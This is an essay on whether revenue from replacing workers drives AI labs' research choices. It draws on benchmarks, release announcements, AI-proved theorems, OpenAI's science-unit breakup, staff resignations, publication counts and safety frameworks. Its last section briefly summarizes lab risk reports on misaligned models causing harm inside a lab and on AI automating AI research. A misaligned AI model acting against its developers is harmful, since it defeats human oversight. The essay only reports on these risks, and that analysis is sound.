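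They conclude that "methodological convenience" explains the pattern better than economic value does. Researchers favor tasks they can describe in a few sentences and check automatically. This is the best evidence so far for ease of checking as an alternative explanation to the wage bill.

The study is less direct evidence about the labs, because university researchers, who have no customer revenue to pursue, built many of the 43 benchmarks. Counting tasks also makes programming look more dominant than it may be in the labs' own research, since anyone can collect hundreds of software bugs from public websites, while a lawyer may need days to write one realistic assignment. The study also would not include the labs' private tests or the training environments they buy from lawyers and bankers.

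Newer benchmarks cover more office work. Artificial Analysis now lists tests of legal assignments, customer support at a bank, medical insurance claims and business software. Companies that sell products for this kind of work wrote several of them. Harvey, which sells AI to lawyers, wrote the legal test, which has tasks from 24 areas of practice. Harvey is also a customer of OpenAI, and OpenAI reported GPT-6.2's score on Harvey's test when it released the model in November.

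Revenue may shape research partly through tests written by customers. A customer writes a test of what it would like to buy, and the labs compete for the top score without having to calculate lawyers' wages.

These newer tests don't settle whether wages or ease of checking matters more, because their designers usually want both. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* describes a benchmark of "economically valuable professional workflows with verifiable outcomes" from 55 sub-industries. This would exclude work that employers pay for but nobody can verify, as well as verifiable puzzles that no employer pays for.

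The research group Epoch AI avoided this by testing models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research, and holding them to the standards it sets for people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average. Models can evidently do much work that is hard to grade, whether or not anyone trained them for it.

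### What the labs announce first

Release announcements in late 2026 led with paid work slightly more often than with science. In September, Anthropic presented Claude Fable 5.1 as its best model for coding and knowledge work. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes research as an "early glimpse" of what AI will do for science. Two months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gave the sciences as much prominence as coding and finance. Its opening examples include difficult software migrations, two open problems in the physics of black holes, and a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 30 hours.

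OpenAI moved the other way. Its *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, opens with charts for scientific computing, unfamiliar puzzle games, very hard mathematics, general command-line work, and business workflows. In November, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* carried the headline "A new standard for professional work". It has main sections on documents, computer use, web design, code and cybersecurity, but none on science. OpenAI still called Astra the best model in the world for scientists, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026).

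An announcement is an advertisement, so the order of its contents mostly reflects what the lab thinks customers want to hear. Statements about training are more informative. OpenAI wrote that GPT-6 Astra combines better computer use with "targeted training for professional environments", which means it trained the model for office work. That is hard to explain if labs simply build general intelligence and then look for uses.

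The scores OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra allow a rough comparison of progress across fields. The table shows how much each lab's new model improved on its predecessor.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (technical work, much of it in software) | 37.3% to 57.9% | 44.5% to 55.8% |
| Terminal-Bench Science (research workflows) | 22.4% to 64.6% | 21.4% to 52.6% |
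| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 18.1% to 41.4% | 17.4% to 31.4% |
| GeneBench Pro (genetics) | 32.3% to 37.1% | not reported |
| MedChemBench (medicinal chemistry) | 47.4% to 49.3% | not reported |
| LifeSciBench (life sciences) | 59.9% to 60.3% | not reported |

The two Terminal-Bench tests are the fairest comparison. In both tests, a model works on the command line and a program checks the result, so they are about equally easy to grade. Software work brings in far more money than research workflows, yet both labs' models improved at least twice as much on the scientific version. This counts against the idea that labs improve mainly what customers already pay for.

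This evidence isn't decisive, because a ten-point gain may be harder on one test than on another, and the scientific scores started lower. Command-line research workflows are also largely programming, so training for software customers may have produced part of the gain. OpenAI's scores in medicinal chemistry and the life sciences hardly changed. Drug discovery is the part of science with the clearest prospect of revenue, so expected profit doesn't explain this pattern very well either.

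Some of the tests have little to do with any large market. OpenAI's table of professional work includes reading the sheet music of string quartets, which few people are likely to do for a living. Astra scored 0.84 out of 1 on this test, and the older model scored 0.19.

### Theorems that no customer ordered

The labs' results in mathematics and computer science are the strongest evidence that revenue from replacing labor does not determine what they work on. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

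On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem that had been open since the late 1970s. It is an algebraic counterpart to the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the theorem rules out any efficient way to calculate the permanent, a quantity computed from a grid of numbers, using only addition and multiplication. Both labs supplied versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

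Anthropic settled the invariant subspace problem on December 2. The question was whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space (roughly, every well-behaved transformation of a space with infinitely many dimensions) maps some smaller closed part of that space into itself. An internal Claude model found an operator that doesn't, with a five-page argument, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras blog, 2026).

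Two days earlier, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of codes that should resist quantum computers. One gives a faster quantum attack on certain lattice problems, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. A panel of cryptographers concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, 2026) that the attack does not break the US standards.

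None of these results replaces an employee whom a customer would otherwise pay, and nobody can patent a theorem and charge for its use. The cryptography results are the closest to a business, since both labs sell models for security work. The pace of the results also makes the research hard to dismiss as a minor side project. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the LessWrong writer djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as solved within six months, compared with a previous record of four in a whole year.

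Two labs with very different mixes of income released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day. This is especially hard to reconcile with the claim that revenue strongly shapes research, since that influence should have made the labs' research diverge. Rivalry may explain some of the overlap, but competing to prove theorems is different from competing for the money employers spend on payroll.

### The enzyme and the dispute over credit

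Biology is a less clear case. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that scientists adapted for editing genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system does.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) that Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team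 cannot see them.

Both accounts could be true, because two groups searching the same public databases may well find the same thing. If people did steer the agents, the finding is weaker evidence of what Claude can do by itself, though it still shows that Anthropic devoted staff time and computing power to biology. The dispute also suggests a risk in doing science in-house, since researchers who pay for Claude may hesitate to show it their unpublished work if they think Anthropic could become a competitor.

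### Why a lab would prove theorems

Models' skill at science, including mathematics, may be a by-product of general reasoning, which labs train because customers pay for it. The commercial models offer some support for this. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra to businesses for office work, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart. The best earlier bound was 240.

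A famous result can take up very little of a lab's research, so the theorems alone don't show that labs devote a large share of their effort to science. The search for the enzyme used about 20,000 agent-hours, which is not much for a company that wants millions of copies of Claude at work. It would help to know how much computing each proof took and how much the labs had trained these models on mathematics beforehand. If a model with no special practice in mathematics could prove such theorems, that would support the view that they are by-products, while heavy spending on mathematical training that didn't improve the labs' products would count against it.

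The labs may also be using the theorems as advertising. OpenAI put its prime number results in a product announcement, and Anthropic published its proofs within weeks of its stock market listing. A famous problem makes a good demonstration because outsiders can see that nobody had solved it before. But three of the four lattice papers report reassuring results about existing systems, which are not the most exciting results to publish, and OpenAI's disproof in May came months before its flagship release. If publicity were the main purpose, labs would choose problems for their fame, time the results to fit launches and share sales, and lose interest once the press did. Outsiders could check most of this by comparing dates.

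Some people at the labs probably just want to make discoveries. This motive would be easiest to see when acting on it costs the lab money, as it did during Anthropic's shortage of computing power in the third quarter. If the company kept its science projects at full size while customers waited, science is a goal in its own right, but if it cut them first, science is closer to an optional extra funded by customers. Anthropic has the figures that would show which it did, but hasn't published them.

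Ease of checking explains the choice of fields better than any of these motives. Most of the major results of 2026 are in mathematics, theoretical computer science and cryptography, where a program like Lean can confirm a proof. In biology, agents found an unusual enzyme in less than a day, but learning what it does takes experiments. The small gains in medicinal chemistry also fit this explanation. djbinder found that counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, a slightly smaller share than among human results, so the AI results aren't only lucky guesses that are quick to confirm.

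The same explanation covers coding, so it accounts for the labs' best business and their best science without reference to wages. It does not account for GDPval or OpenAI's targeted training for professional environments. In both cases the labs took on work that is expensive to grade, most plausibly because employers spend money on that work. Revenue from labor therefore seems to add office work to what labs would have pursued anyway, more than it crowds out science.

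The next two years should test this further. If models keep solving open problems in mathematics while their automation rate on freelance projects stalls, labs are probably choosing which abilities to push by what they can grade. If progress in mathematics slows while labs hire thousands more lawyers and designers to grade by hand, the wage bill better explains their choices.

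## Reorganizations and staff accounts: what changed inside the labs

OpenAI broke up its science unit in April 2026, a month after a top executive told staff to concentrate on coding tools and business customers. Among the frontier labs, this is the closest thing to a before-and-after test of whether revenue crowds out science. People who quit OpenAI and Anthropic have also described pressures on research there, though most of their complaints are not about replacing workers.

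### The short life of OpenAI for Science

Kevin Weil, OpenAI's former chief product officer, founded OpenAI for Science in September 2025. Weil (2025) announced on X that it would build "the next great scientific instrument", a platform to speed up discovery. He planned to hire a small team of academics who were world-class in their fields, "completely AI-pilled" and great at communicating science. They would work with a few OpenAI researchers to prove that AI models were ready to accelerate fundamental science. The unit's job was therefore partly to win scientists over.

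In January 2026 the unit launched Prism. OpenAI's *Introducing Prism* (2026) describes a free workspace for writing papers in LaTeX, the typesetting language most mathematicians and physicists use, with the model GPT-5.2 built in. A researcher could ask it to revise a draft, find related papers, or turn a picture of a whiteboard into equations. OpenAI planned to sell more powerful features through paid ChatGPT plans. It also predicted that AI would change science in 2026 about as much as it had changed software development in 2025.

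Then in March, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told a company-wide meeting, "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests." The Wall Street Journal, cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to merge ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas browser* (2026), reported the remark and said OpenAI would concentrate on coding tools and business customers. Peers's *OpenAI, Musk and Focus* gives much the same account. Simo called Anthropic's success a "wake-up call". Anthropic had made fewer bets than OpenAI, and its coding agent had won a large part of the market.

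Weil announced on April 17 that he was leaving, less than eight months after his unit was formed. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was folding the unit's work into its model development, product and infrastructure groups, according to Quartz (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI loses three executives in one swoop* reports that Prism and its team went to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

### Why the break-up is hard to interpret

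OpenAI may not have sacrificed science to its business customers, although The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI* more or less concludes that it did, and treats the official word, "decentralised", as a euphemism for dismantlement. The same article says that the unit's work would continue in other research groups. The connection with Simo's speech is also looser than it looks, because the Journal did not include science among the projects it blamed for spreading OpenAI too thin, which were the Sora video generator, the Atlas web browser, a hardware device, and shopping in ChatGPT.

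Simo had also gone on medical leave two weeks before the unit ended, so she may have had little to do with the final decision. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) reports that she announced just before her leave that OpenAI was buying a talk show. The purchase suggests that OpenAI was not dropping everything unrelated to coding and office work.

It is also unclear whether Weil left because OpenAI was dissolving his team, or OpenAI dissolved the team because its founder was leaving. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026) reports that he left during a wider reorganization of OpenAI's products, which is consistent with either explanation.

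In the same reorganization, OpenAI ended the Sora app, which was neither science nor office work. Sora cost roughly $1 million a day to run, while its users fell from a peak of around a million to fewer than 500,000. A video generator could in principle do the work of many animators and camera crews, so OpenAI would have had some reason to keep Sora if it had been choosing products by the wages they might replace. A shortage of computing power and the prospect of near-term revenue explain the decision better.

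Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that the researchers behind Sora would keep working on simulating the physical world, now to help develop robots. Robots could eventually replace a lot of paid labor, so this new purpose fits the claim about abilities slightly better than the app's closure does, although any revenue from it is probably years away.

Bill Peebles, who led Sora, left on the same day as Weil. In his farewell, he argued that research like Sora needs to be insulated from a company's core product priorities. This is the most direct statement from a departing OpenAI manager in 2026 that commercial priorities can damage research, though he had just lost his own project to them. His complaint would apply equally to a company that made all its money from advertising, so it isn't specific to revenue from replacing labor.

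Even the move to Codex may have had a technical reason. A LaTeX paper, like a program, is a text file full of commands, so a team that builds an editor for one has useful skills for the other. Weil had also planned only a small unit, so the transfer of one of its products is weak evidence about how the company divides its research.

The reorganization is better evidence about products. Once OpenAI's leaders decided that Anthropic was winning the business market, they redirected staff and computing power toward that market within weeks. Businesses already supplied more than 40% of OpenAI's revenue, and the company expected them to supply half by the end of 2026. If revenue shapes what labs build, labs whose sources of revenue become more alike should also build more similar products, and in this case they did. It's less clear that they did so to replace workers. Simo talked about "productivity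 on the business front", which could equally mean helping employees or replacing them.

### What OpenAI has done in science since

If OpenAI had given up on science, its scientific output should have fallen noticeably after April. The day before Weil left, his unit released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) that it optimized the model for scientific work and improved its understanding of chemistry, protein engineering and genomics. Dyno Therapeutics tested the model on unpublished RNA sequences and compared the results with 57 earlier scores from human experts. The best of the model's ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile of the experts at predicting what a sequence does, and at about the 84th at designing new sequences. Taking the best of ten favors the model, but the test is still good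 evidence that OpenAI had put real work into biology.

That work continued without Weil. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026) describes an updated version for research "at enterprise scale". In September the company made the model available to eligible organizations worldwide, with published prices from October 5. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids, that same September.

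In October OpenAI bought Orchestra Bio and said it would combine the startup's technology with Rosalind. According to Mills, scientists can delegate monitoring studies, tracking timelines and spotting possible delays to Orchestra's agents. A day after the purchase, OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* described a project with PerturbAI and Scripps Research, in which agents searched data from millions of brain cells for clues about diseases such as Alzheimer's and Parkinson's.

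In November, OpenAI resumed courting scientists, which had been part of Weil's original plan. It started a blog where researchers can describe how they use AI, including "where a method falls short" (*Our new blog for science*). It also offered 200,000 academic researchers free access to its best models (*Science*). If that access were worth $20 a month per researcher, the offer would total $48 million a year, about 0.2% of the $25 billion in revenue OpenAI projected for 2026. Some of the researchers will presumably become paying customers or take jobs at companies that are.

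OpenAI seems to have kept doing science but shifted its science product toward drug companies. Prism was free, and its team moved to a coding product. OpenAI charges for Rosalind, whose customers include Amgen and Moderna and whose advisory partners include McKinsey. The theory of directed technical change would predict this shift, since drug companies can pay and most mathematicians can't. But the Navier–Stokes proof doesn't fit that explanation, and neither Rosalind nor the proof has much to do with replacing labor.

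Outsiders can see OpenAI's announcements but not how many people and computers it assigned to science before and after April. The scores it published with GPT-6 Astra in September are a small reason for doubt, because the model barely improved in medicinal chemistry and the life sciences. But OpenAI may have put that effort into Rosalind instead.

Some researchers have left to do science elsewhere. *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup* (Dina, 2026) reports that Wang was in talks to raise $200 million for a drug discovery company that had no name or product yet. Liam Fedus, once a vice president of research at OpenAI, had earlier co-founded the materials company Periodic Labs. Both may have felt that OpenAI no longer had room for their work, but the enormous sums investors were offering people with their experience would have been reason enough to leave even a lab that strongly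 supported science.

### Three labs with different incomes

Google DeepMind is a useful comparison because it depends much less on selling AI agents. Its parent company, Alphabet, earned about three-quarters of its 2024 revenue from advertising. If money from replacing labor draws labs away from science, DeepMind should do the most science and Anthropic, which earns most of its money from businesses that use Claude, should do the least.

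| Lab | Main income | Where it does science | What changed in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Subscriptions and usage charges, increasingly from businesses | OpenAI for Science until April 2026, then several research groups and a life sciences team | Broke up the unit, began charging for GPT-Rosalind, bought Orchestra Bio |
| Anthropic | Usage charges, mostly to businesses | Life sciences staff and a biological research lab | Bought Coefficient Bio, launched Claude Science, announced the lab and its own drug programs |
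| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's advertising | Research teams inside the lab, and Isomorphic Labs as a separate drug company | Isomorphic raised $600 million in March 2025 |

DeepMind has the longest record in science. Its AlphaFold system predicts the shapes of proteins, and two DeepMind researchers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for that work. Alphabet set up Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to use the work to develop drugs. Because Isomorphic is a separate company with its own investors and pharmaceutical partners, a manager at Google can't move its staff to a coding product the way OpenAI moved the Prism team.

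Anthropic fits the prediction badly. In April 2026, the month OpenAI broke up its science unit, Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio for roughly $400 million, according to a report in The Information that Mills cites. Claude Science followed in June and the biological research lab in September. Anthropic, which has perhaps the strongest financial interest of any lab in selling work to businesses, was expanding its science while OpenAI, which has more consumer revenue, was reorganizing.

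One explanation is that Anthropic already had the coding customers OpenAI was trying to win, so it could look for the next market. Mills says both labs are trying to expand beyond coding and cybersecurity, and that investors want to know how far they can go. In that case, coding revenue may pay for science rather than displace it, at least at a lab that is ahead. OpenAI's narrower focus would then be due more to its bad year than to the kind of work it sells.

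DeepMind's record has other possible explanations. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis wanted to use AI for science long before chatbots earned any money, and he also runs Isomorphic. Alphabet made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, while OpenAI projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026. A lab with a rich parent company can wait ten years for a drug, wherever the parent's money comes from. Three labs are too few to reliably separate the effects of the source of income, its size, and the founders' interests.

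Earning money from discoveries can also distort research. When DeepMind and Isomorphic published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, they withheld the code and limited how outside scientists could use the system. Many scientists objected because they couldn't properly check the results. The companies released the code six months later, for academic use only. A lab has a reason to hide a protein model if it runs a drug business, but not if it only sells agents that replace office workers.

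### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

The staff complaint most closely connected to replacing workers came from OpenAI's economists. In December 2025 WIRED reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do, such as lost jobs. Tom Cunningham, a member of the economic research team, had left in September, and at least one other member had also left. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that Cunningham wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. DigiconAsia, summarizing the same reporting, wrote that OpenAI had scaled back studies of which jobs were vulnerable.

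Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied to these concerns in an internal message that WIRED obtained. He did not think OpenAI should avoid hard subjects, but he argued that because it puts AI into the world and is more than a research institute, it should build solutions as well as point out problems. A spokesperson told WIRED that the economists' work covered disruption as well as benefits.

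Kwon's position is reasonable for a company but awkward for a research team. Suppose an economist at OpenAI found that AI agents were lowering bookkeepers' pay. OpenAI has no product that would restore their wages, and a rule that problems should come with solutions could delay the paper indefinitely, even if nobody intended to suppress it. Academic economists routinely publish such findings without proposing a remedy.

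Whether revenue explains the alleged reluctance is less clear. A company that hopes to save on bookkeepers is unlikely to cancel its contract because a study found that AI replaces them. If anything, the study would be good advertising. It would alarm voters and legislators much more than customers, so OpenAI was probably worried about losing public legitimacy and facing regulation as a result, rather than about losing sales. That worry still connects the dispute to labor substitution, because OpenAI would have little to fear from research on job losses if its products could not cause any.

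The evidence is limited. WIRED's sources were anonymous, and a company can reject a paper because it is weak. Cunningham also co-wrote the study *How People Use ChatGPT*, which OpenAI published the month he left. To judge the complaint, an outsider would need to know which studies the team proposed and what happened to each.

Anthropic has published the kind of findings that OpenAI's economists allegedly found hard to release, including tentative signs of slower hiring among young workers and a falling share of beginners among its own technical recruits. So a lab can earn a great deal from selling AI that does people's work and still publish research on how this affects workers. Outside researchers suspected that the finding about Anthropic's own recruits was partly an advertisement, which again suggests that customers don't mind such results.

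### The resignations of September and October 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He announced it on X, saying that the labs were developing AI unsafely and underestimating what it could do (MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that his stock options would have vested two months later. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so he probably gave up a lot of money. That is a good reason to think he meant what he said, though it doesn't make him right about the danger.

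Coxon blamed competitive pressure as well as poor safety. The complaint about competitive pressure is mainly about the race between labs. Two labs that sold nothing could still race to build the most capable model, as rival governments might. Revenue makes the race faster, because labs spend it on computers and lose customers if they fall behind. But Coxon's main concern was the danger of the technology, and he would presumably have had that concern even if every customer had been a hospital looking for cures.

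*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). He and Coxon largely agreed about the danger but disagreed about whether to keep working at Anthropic, and Hubinger stayed. A resignation alone is therefore weak evidence of how a lab's research differs from what its remaining staff believe.

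By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026), from the outlet Digital Market Reports, says that Robinson called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Robinson was well placed to see whether release dates took priority over safety tests, but that complaint would be about commercial pressure in general or the race between labs, rather than revenue from replacing labor in particular. A "broken" culture could also have causes unrelated to money. OpenAI's reply is about pace and controls, and doesn't depend on what its customers use its products for.

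Other people who left OpenAI gave reasons even less related to replacing labor. The Next Web reports that some had ethical objections to a contract with the US Defense Department, and others disliked moving from ambitious research to the routine work of making ChatGPT faster and more reliable for large customers. The second complaint is about revenue and supports the idea that serving paying customers takes up researchers' time. But customers would want a faster, more reliable model for almost any purpose, not only to replace workers.

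### Who stays silent

Most people who know how the labs make these decisions have not spoken publicly. A researcher who moved from OpenAI for Science to another team and likes the new job has no reason to write a farewell post, and reporters have little reason to call. Public accounts therefore overrepresent people who were unhappy enough to leave. They also omit unhappy people who stay, perhaps because they think they can do more good inside or because their shares have not vested.

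People who leave on good terms can reveal just as little. Weil called his time at OpenAI "mind-expanding", and press accounts of his farewell include no complaint about the end of his unit. He may have had none, but a former executive who wants to raise money or work with the company again has good reason to be polite. So does a researcher starting a drug company that may need OpenAI's models.

Contracts keep other employees from speaking publicly. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements forbade departing employees to criticize the company, and that people who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI apologized, dropped the terms and said that it had never taken anyone's equity. Ordinary confidentiality rules still cover unreleased research, budgets and the allocation of computing power. A former employee can say that a lab is reckless without breaking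 those rules, but probably can't reveal that it moved a thousand chips from biology research to serving a bank. Former employees can therefore complain publicly about recklessness much more easily than about how revenue directs research, so the greater number of complaints about recklessness is weak evidence that it is the more common problem.

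## Publications and safety frameworks: which risks the labs study

Outsiders can learn which dangers the labs study from the papers they publish and the safety tests they describe. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) counted the papers and found very little about the harm AI products do once people are using them. They attribute much of this gap to business incentives. Their count is useful, but it supports that explanation less well than they suggest.

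### What the labs had published by early 2025

Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, including Stanford and MIT. The researchers divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so if two of four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half a paper.

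The researchers used OpenAI's o3-mini model to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, then sorted them into eight topics. The companies had the most influence in alignment and in testing models, and most of that work concerns models before release. Universities had come to do almost all the research on ethics and bias, which covers errors that fall more heavily on people of a particular race, gender or income. Such errors can matter a great deal when a company uses AI to screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan.

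Strauss and colleagues also searched the titles and abstracts of all the papers for words linked to eight high-stakes areas. Only 67 company papers (4%) and 217 university papers (6%) matched. The shares in this table are their counts divided by each group's total.

| Area | University papers | Company papers | Share of university papers | Share of company papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
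| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Accuracy is the only area that companies clearly favored. It covers coding errors and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, and its share of company papers was about twice its share of university papers. Paying customers notice these errors quickly. Misinformation mostly harms people who aren't the lab's customers, and its share of company papers was about a third of its share of university papers. These differences fit the idea that labs prefer to study risks that hurt their customers. Medicine fits less well, because hospitals are customers too,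 though nine papers are too few to support much of a conclusion.

The 4% figure is a share of all the companies' papers on generative AI, including those on making models faster or cheaper, so it doesn't mean that 96% of safety research ignored these areas. Only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers that the search counted were about safety, and the rest might describe a better tool for doctors or banks. But a keyword search also misses relevant papers that use different words.

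None of the eight areas is employment, which is a bigger problem for the question of labor. The search terms include "hiring" and "recruiting", which would find papers on AI that screens applicants, but there are no terms for unemployment or wages. The study therefore can't show whether the labs neglect job loss.

### Whether business incentives explain the gap

Strauss and colleagues have a plausible account of how money could produce this pattern. A lab keeps logs of what people ask its models and what goes wrong. Those logs could reveal bias, leaks of private data or manipulation, and the lab has a reason not to publish anything about them because it might help someone sue. University researchers would be willing to publish such findings, but they can't see the logs. One of the paper's examples is the chatbot company Character.ai, which faces lawsuits over bots that allegedly encouraged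 teenagers to harm themselves. None of the papers in the sample was about addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

However, universities have no AI product to protect, and only 6% of their papers covered these areas. If business incentives were the main cause, the gap would probably be wider than two percentage points. Universities may neglect these areas because they lack access to logs, which would mean that they and companies do so for different reasons, but the paper doesn't test this. Companies also devoted 16% of their papers to safety and reliability, compared with 12% for universities.

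Strauss and colleagues name a second cause, which they call "x-risk" ideology. People who worry that AI could end human civilization tend to see the model itself as the danger, so they study it before anyone uses it. Such people were influential at the labs early on. The paper cannot separate this group's influence from that of customers, because both would lead to more work on alignment and less on misinformation.

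Published papers also leave out a lab's private research. Google DeepMind published much less in 2024 than in 2023, and Strauss and colleagues cite reporting that it may be holding research back for competitive reasons. If so, business interests affect what the public can read, but not necessarily what scientists study. OpenAI's economists made a similar complaint about publishing.

The sample also ends in March 2025, before most of the revenue that might have changed the labs' research had arrived. Expected revenue could have had an effect earlier, but the sample can't show how the agents' commercial success affected that research.

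A better test would separate the five companies, because they earn money in very different ways. Google and Meta earn most of theirs from advertising, so they have reason to worry about misinformation and addictive products, over which regulators and advertisers already pressure them. Anthropic has more reason to worry about agents that break a customer's software. Strauss and colleagues mostly discuss these areas for the companies as a group, and 67 papers may have been too few to divide among five companies.

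In 2024 Oscar Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, reviewed technical safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Strauss and colleagues say their own later results broadly confirm that review, so the finding that the companies' papers emphasize alignment and testing is fairly secure. But Delaney and colleagues left out research on harm after release, so their review can't confirm the 4% figure.

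### What the safety frameworks cover

A safety framework is a lab's published rules on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. It may reveal priorities better than a list of papers, because a lab that includes a danger in its framework is promising to spend money on it. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, in September 2023 and had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses those risks as of August.

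| Lab | Document | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | *Risk Report*, August 2026 | Misaligned models, AI that automates AI research, biological and chemical weapons |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 version | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 version | Biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI that automates AI research, misaligned models |

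These dangers do not include job loss or dependence on AI. Harmful manipulation comes closest to dependence, but Google DeepMind uses the term for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations. The term does not cover a doctor who slowly loses a skill because the software is usually right.

The criteria in OpenAI's 2025 framework help explain the omission. OpenAI tracks a danger if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new because of AI, and if the harm would be either sudden or impossible to repair. The framework counts hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage as severe, so mass unemployment could easily qualify as severe. But people usually lose jobs over months or years, and governments can do something about it, so unemployment would probably fail the last test. A lab with no interest in selling labor could reasonably have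 chosen the same criteria.

The frameworks are fairly strong evidence against the idea that labs study only what bothers their customers. A bank that buys an AI agent isn't worried that the agent will help someone make a virus. If anything, safeguards against biological weapons annoy paying biologists by making models refuse innocent questions. Labs have selfish reasons to prevent a catastrophe, since it could bring lawsuits or a ban, but those reasons would apply even if they earned all their money from curing diseases.

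Anthropic's *Risk Report* is even further from customers' concerns. It devotes more than 60 pages to the danger that a misaligned model could do great harm in a high-stakes setting. It concludes that such a catastrophe is more likely to come from Anthropic's own use of Claude than from customers' use, so much of the analysis is about what Claude might do inside Anthropic.

Automated research matters to both Anthropic's safety framework and its business plan. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says the framework's threshold for automated research concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI abilities improve. Anthropic had warned investors that it might reach the threshold soon, and on November 10 it told them that it had, based on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models". The safety document for its newest model, dated November 9, said that this model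 probably hadn't met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the safety document is about a single model and the statement to investors is about where the research is going.

Investors could take this admission as very good news, since it means that Anthropic expects its research to speed up enormously. Making it so soon before selling shares may therefore be only weak evidence that money doesn't distort Anthropic's safety assessments. It would be stronger evidence if a lab announced that it had crossed a threshold that made its product harder to sell.

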